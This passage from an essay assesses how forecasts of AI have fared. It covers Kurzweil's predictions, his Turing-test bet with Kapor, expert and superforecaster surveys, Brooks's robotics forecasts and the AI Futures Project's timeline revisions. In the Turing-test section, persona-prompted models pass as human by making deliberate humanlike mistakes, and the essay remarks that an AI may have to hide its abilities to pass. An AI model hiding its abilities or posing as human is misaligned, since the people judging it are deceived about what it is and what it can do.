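Most of the other failed predictions may also just be late, and another of Armstrong's readers distinguished two possible patterns of delay. Kurzweil might be about ten years too early on everything, in which case his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true by 2029. Or change might take twice as long as he expects, so that his twenty-year predictions take forty years and come true around 2039. For his 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029, the first correction gives 2039 and the second gives 2059. Professional forecasters now mostly expect human-level AI before 2059, so the delay in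 his other predictions may not carry over to AI.

### Trends and guesses about products

Kurzweil says his most important predictions are his exponential graphs, not his descriptions of daily life. In his 2010 self-assessment, he also limited the law of accelerating returns to information technologies, though he had earlier said it applied to all technology. As an example of a technology the law doesn't cover, he gave razors, which went from one blade to two and then four but won't necessarily go to eight.

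This makes medicine an important test. Kurzweil wrote that medical progress had been linear because it depended on accidental discoveries, and that sequencing the genome had turned medicine into an information technology. By his reasoning, its progress should then have become exponential.

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, people's remaining life expectancy would grow by more than a year every year. Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, points out that Kurzweil started from an inflated figure, saying life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually when the true increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, an 18-year delay in 15 years. Life expectancy at birth in the United States has risen by only about two years since 2001.

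Genome sequencing became exponentially cheaper, as Kurzweil expected, but lifespans haven't grown at anything like the same rate. Researchers have to find out what the genes do, develop treatments, test them for years and get them to patients before cheaper sequencing can lengthen lives. The trend in sequencing prices doesn't predict when any of those steps will be finished.

Kurzweil's predictions about everyday technology have a similar problem. For 2019, he predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely. Both predictions failed, though the technology had existed for about ten years. In 2020, both came true for a while in many places because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Faster computers made remote meetings possible, but when they became normal depended on people's preferences and the pandemic.

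Armstrong concluded that readers should pay more attention to Kurzweil's models than to his interpretation of them. Luu, a software engineer who writes about technology, thinks the models are the problem. In his view, Kurzweil expects exponential growth in nearly every field and looks at the shape of a curve without studying what produces it. Luu says that when Kurzweil was predicting double exponential growth in computing, university courses were already teaching that the rapid improvement in chips would soon slow.

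Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, though more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, and his failed predictions about products, such as computers worn as earrings, are not a reason to reject that trend. But if he had simply guessed badly about products, some of his misses should have been too cautious. Nearly all were too optimistic, which suggests that he overestimates how quickly improvements in computing change the rest of life.

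Luu scored Kurzweil at only 7%, using a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. This score isn't directly comparable to the volunteers' 42%, which came from different graders and a different list. Luu also reviewed other well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the author Patrick Dixon 10%. For contrast, he added people he remembered as good forecasters, and he admits that choosing them this way could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. A percentage is therefore of little use in judging a forecaster unless we also know how hard the predictions were.

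Linch (2022) notes that Luu was disagreeing with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who took a more favorable view of futurists. Karnofsky had looked at science fiction writers' predictions, many of them made more than thirty years ahead, and thought their record was fine. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

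Kurzweil's best-known prediction has much clearer rules than the predictions in his book. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They put up $20,000, which will go to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

Kurzweil argued that computers would have more than enough power by then and that reverse engineering the brain would supply the software. A machine with human-level language skills, he said, could then learn from what people have written. Kapor answered that people learn by living in a body, with emotions and physical sensations, and that much of what they know never gets written down. He thought a skilled judge could therefore identify a computer that had only read about human life.

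*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of three people organizes the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, fill two of the places and together choose the third member.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. The fourth contestant is the computer.
3. Each judge interviews each contestant by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The contestants may invent their life stories.
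4. Each judge decides whether each contestant is a human or a machine, then ranks all four from least to most human.
5. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat those of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test considerably harder. A computer could convince every judge that it was human and still fail because the judges found the three people more convincing. Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail a trial by chance, since people would sometimes be ranked last too. Each session must have at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

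They also bar human judges and contestants whose intelligence is enhanced by a machine, whether an implant or an outside computer. In 2002 this may have looked like a precaution against Kurzweil's more exotic forecasts, but it now also prevents a judge from asking a chatbot for help.

In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would then win the money, but Kurzweil says his own vision would still be essentially correct, because Kapor's skepticism implies that Kurzweil is wrong by centuries. A pass in 2033 would indeed be much closer to Kurzweil's view than to Kapor's. But the bet is only about 2029, a date Kurzweil accepted.

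### A Turing test that AI has passed

In May 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a study in which AI passed a shorter Turing test. According to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had a judge text with two hidden participants at once, a person and an AI, and then decide which was human.

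According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the judges found GPT-4.5 more convincingly human than the actual people.

The test differs from the one in the bet in almost every way. The conversation length and the description of the judges come from the 2025 preprint.

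| | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen's study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Contestants | Three people and one computer | One person and one AI |
| Time | Two hours with each contestant | Five minutes with both at once |
| Decision | Human or machine for each, then a ranking | Which of the two is human |
| Standard for passing | Fool two judges and match or beat two people | Be picked at least as often as the person |

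A judge in the bet therefore has at least 24 times as long with each contestant. Longer conversations give a model more chances to contradict itself, forget something or make a mistake that no person would. Another team put no time limit on its conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and all but one of the participants spotted the AI. GPT-4.5 might have done better, and the strongest models of late 2026 are certainly more capable.

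The winning models in Jones and Bergen's study had been told to adopt a particular character and writing style. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36%, according to Newswav's *AI can finally pass the Turing test better than a human*. The character worked partly by leading the model to make humanlike mistakes. Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what doing so requires.

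The bet's rules don't stop anyone from giving the computer similar instructions. But the result weakens the link between the Turing test and intelligence, because an AI may have to hide abilities to pass. The study also counts against Kapor's reasoning, at least for short conversations, because GPT-4.5 persuaded most judges after learning mostly from text, without living in a body. Kurzweil was also wrong about how the software would be developed, since nobody built GPT-4.5 by reverse engineering a brain.

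Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. Barnett (2020) posted a question specifically about this bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on the forecasting site Metaculus. On October 30, 2025, the combined forecast of 525 people was an 85% chance that Kurzweil would win. On a related Metaculus question, about when an AI will first pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges who are trying to expose it, the median answer was May 2029, less than eight months before the bet's deadline. Those forecasters were therefore much less sure that an AI would pass such a test in time, so the 85% may partly reflect a belief that the bet's rules are easier.

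## How other forecasts of AI have fared

Nearly all of Kurzweil's wrong predictions gave dates that were too early. The AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s also gave dates that were too early, some of them by decades. Since about 2022, forecasts of what AI software can do have mostly been too late, while forecasts about robots and self-driving cars have usually still been too early.

### The early optimists

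In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) notes that this did not happen until 1997. Other pioneers made similar predictions about AI in general.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | Based on a growth trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
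| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | No |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" exists, more likely than not | 2000 | No |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is largely solved | About 1997 | No |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Yes |

Simon and Minsky generalized from the programs of their day, which could prove theorems in logic or solve calculus problems. Since people find these tasks hard, it was natural to expect that machines would soon manage the tasks people find easy. But seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be much harder for machines than calculus, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox.

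I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". This resembles Kurzweil's premise that better tools build better tools. But Good's feedback loop starts only once the first such machine exists, so he couldn't use it to predict when that machine would be built.

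Only Moravec based his forecast on extrapolation. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he put the brain at 10^13 calculations per second and extended the falling price of computing. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. The hardware came early, since a graphics card that sold for $699 in 2017 exceeds 10^13 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. His trend was sound, but he wrongly expected humanlike software to arrive along with the hardware.

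### Usually about twenty years away

A website of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, who organized the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala used a broader sample. From a database of 257 published predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, reduced each date to a single year and calculated how many years after the prediction it fell.

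Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions they studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and recent ones resembled old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, but the data didn't support it.

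These results suggest that experts knew nothing useful about the date that other people didn't. They aren't evidence that AI is far away, though, because forecasters who always predict AI in twenty years will eventually be right. The sample may also lean toward early dates, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction. Kurzweil doesn't fit the pattern, because he has kept the same date since 1999, when it was thirty years away.

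### Milestones that came early

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers on 32 specific achievements as well as human-level AI. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers in 2023 and found no bias in either direction. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range, because AI still couldn't do it.

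The 2022 survey repeated the questions with mostly different researchers, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years.

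| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
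| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as winning at poker. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem. The two surveys were six years apart, and the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later between them. It would have moved six years later if researchers had given the same number of years each time.

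The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. A grader in 2023 could mark a forecast for 2066 as wrong only if AI had already proved such theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 easily meets that standard, so the forecast was about forty years too late. Any early grading has this problem, because the most pessimistic forecasts take longest to test.

People who are good at forecasting in general did no better than experts on AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups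 were about equally accurate overall.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with results on three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI achieved, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

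The groups also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Experts predicted 2030 and superforecasters 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A Google system reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that the world will change less than people expect, but that assumption probably made this forecast less accurate.

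Forecasts about open problems in mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. (The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize.) AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, two years after the survey.

A later panel's forecast was closer but still too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about a 6% chance per year, but it happened within about a year.

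### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

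Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists, yet AI nearly reached his 2030 figure more than three years early. He also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. He expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

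Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualized revenue (the current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes off unusually fast, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

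Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to see a rise in score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points rather than as a doubling.

His conclusion is limited because it covers a short period and most of the forecasts were about benchmarks and revenue, both of which grew quickly. He made only a handful of formal forecasts and calls them rushed. Three of the results fell within his stated ranges, and he greatly underestimated progress on the other two. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

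Todd is probably too kind to some company leaders. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous site that tracks 11 prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four of them wrong. Those four included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by then. Amodei's forecast looks late rather than wrong, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, so it fits Todd's rule, but Musk's fits much less well.

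### Robots and self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks, who gave 2200 as his date for human-level AI, also makes forecasts that people can check sooner. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most of them give the earliest year something could happen ("no earlier than"), and others give a year by which it will happen.

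Brooks's caution about driverless cars has mostly proved right. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His own worst miss was about a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere in part of a major city. He expected one no earlier than 2032, but at the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this".

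Brooks doesn't fully accept this as a miss, because people still help the cars remotely. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked intersections. He is right that companies had promised cars that needed no such help. But a passenger can now ride across San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, which is most of what people cared about, so it seems fairer to count his date as too late.

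Brooks's forecast of how quickly such services would spread looks better. He said they would reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo operated in five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass 50 during 2029, so an exponential extrapolation supports his forecast.

Robots have improved even more slowly than Brooks expected. He had hoped that by about 2025 a laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a package from a van into a house. In July 2026, he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had plausibly shown one (Brooks, 2026). He also knew of no robot that could reliably help an elderly person with even one task such as washing or getting out of bed.

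Others in the field are still far more optimistic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report from October, says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability that year. The best systems could do complex tasks they had seen before, but were very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. One hopeful sign was that a model from the startup Physical Intelligence almost loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it hadn't been trained to do.

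A simple count of Brooks's correct predictions overstates his accuracy because of how he words them. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if something happens too soon, so a forecaster who expects everything to be late will rarely be wrong. In July 2026 he settled seven predictions ahead of their dates. He was right on the six that said "no earlier than" and too optimistic on the only one that said "by", which was about regular tourist flights to the edge of space. These forecasts were still better than the executives', but they show only that he was right to expect delays, not that he could predict their length.

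Brooks underrated language models. In 2018 he made a good forecast that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. After they arrived, Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quoted him as saying that they "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off. Hiltzik's *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported his warning a year later that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", but investment grew enormously.

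By November 2026, Brooks had changed his tone. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for almost two centuries but was no use for airplanes. He says current methods may also reach a limit, but nobody knows when. This claim is much easier to defend than his earlier warnings, partly because it gives no date.

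His good and bad forecasts differ mainly in subject. Brooks points out that research, hype and the spread of products move at different speeds. A language model can reach millions of people within days of its release, but a company has to build each robot, make it safe around people and repair it when it breaks. Software developers could also train models on existing text, but nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel when they pick things up.

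### How forecasters revised their dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published revisions to its forecasts unusually often. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later update raised the estimate to 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, but much closer to the actual pace than most forecasts from the same period.

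The project's forecast dates moved later and then earlier again. One of its milestones, the automated coder, is an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another, the superhuman AI researcher, is an AI so capable that a company would rather do research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

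| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* shows fully automated coding in early 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier, and he gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

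The gap between the first two rows overstates how far Kokotajlo changed his mind, because the scenario showed the course its authors thought most likely, not the date by which they gave even odds. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that he moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates little but added two ways to estimate them, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

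The sharp change in November came mostly from METR's study of Anthropic. From that study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4%. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All of this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

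Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and if later measurements come out near its low end, the forecast dates could move later by a year or more.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. Differences in definition can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. The panel answered before METR's study came out. Its members have also tended to underestimate AI, as Murphy and colleagues' Millennium Prize forecast shows, although underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that their 2050 forecast is too late.

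### Would extrapolating trends have worked better?

The clearest test comes from predictions about AI's own skill at forecasting. On a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared their predictions with results from ForecastBench, a test in which AI models and people forecast real events. A straight line fitted to the models' scores and extended forward reached the superforecasters' level in late 2026. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably reached that level.

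Whether AI has fully matched superforecasters is still disputed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the questions settled so far favor short-term topics with plenty of data, and that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* instead compared AI with top professional forecasters, and projected that AI would need about six more months to match them. By either comparison, the forecast based on the trend was off by months, and Silver's was apparently off by about a decade.

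Trends can also correct forecasts that are too fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were good arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, perhaps with a time horizon of 8 hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reports that the horizon was in fact doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's later scale. Starting from GPT-5, doubling every 135 days gives a horizon of about 9 hours in February 2026, and doubling every 210 days gives about 6.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though its error range includes both projections.

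These examples favor the most recent trend, but a forecaster still has to decide where that trend begins. FrontierMath shows how much this can matter. If we treat a score as the odds of solving a problem and assume the odds multiply at a steady rate, two starting points give very different forecasts:

| Starting score, late 2024 | Score at the end of 2025 | Projection for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
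| 2%, before OpenAI's o3 model | 40.7% | 91% |
| 24%, with o3 | 40.7% | 55% |

Models actually reached 94%. Both projections were closer than Todd's 32%, but the comparison is unfair to him because he made his forecast months before the 2025 result was known.

People can also do well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected models to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Respondents were also close on several other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd had more recent data when he made his own FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, but he predicted less than 40% for the end of 2026 because he was hedging between two trends.

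Since 2022, extrapolation would probably have predicted AI benchmark scores better than most experts did, at least for forecasts a year or two ahead. It helps much less where nobody has measured progress consistently. For example, Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need remote help, so outsiders can't project when the cars will stop needing it. Moravec's failed 1988 forecast shows that even an accurate trend can mislead if it measures the wrong thing.

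The AI Futures Project's November update relies partly on simple extrapolations, most of which predict a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the extrapolations is linear. It extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, without assuming any further speedup from automation. Lifland and colleagues find that it still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.
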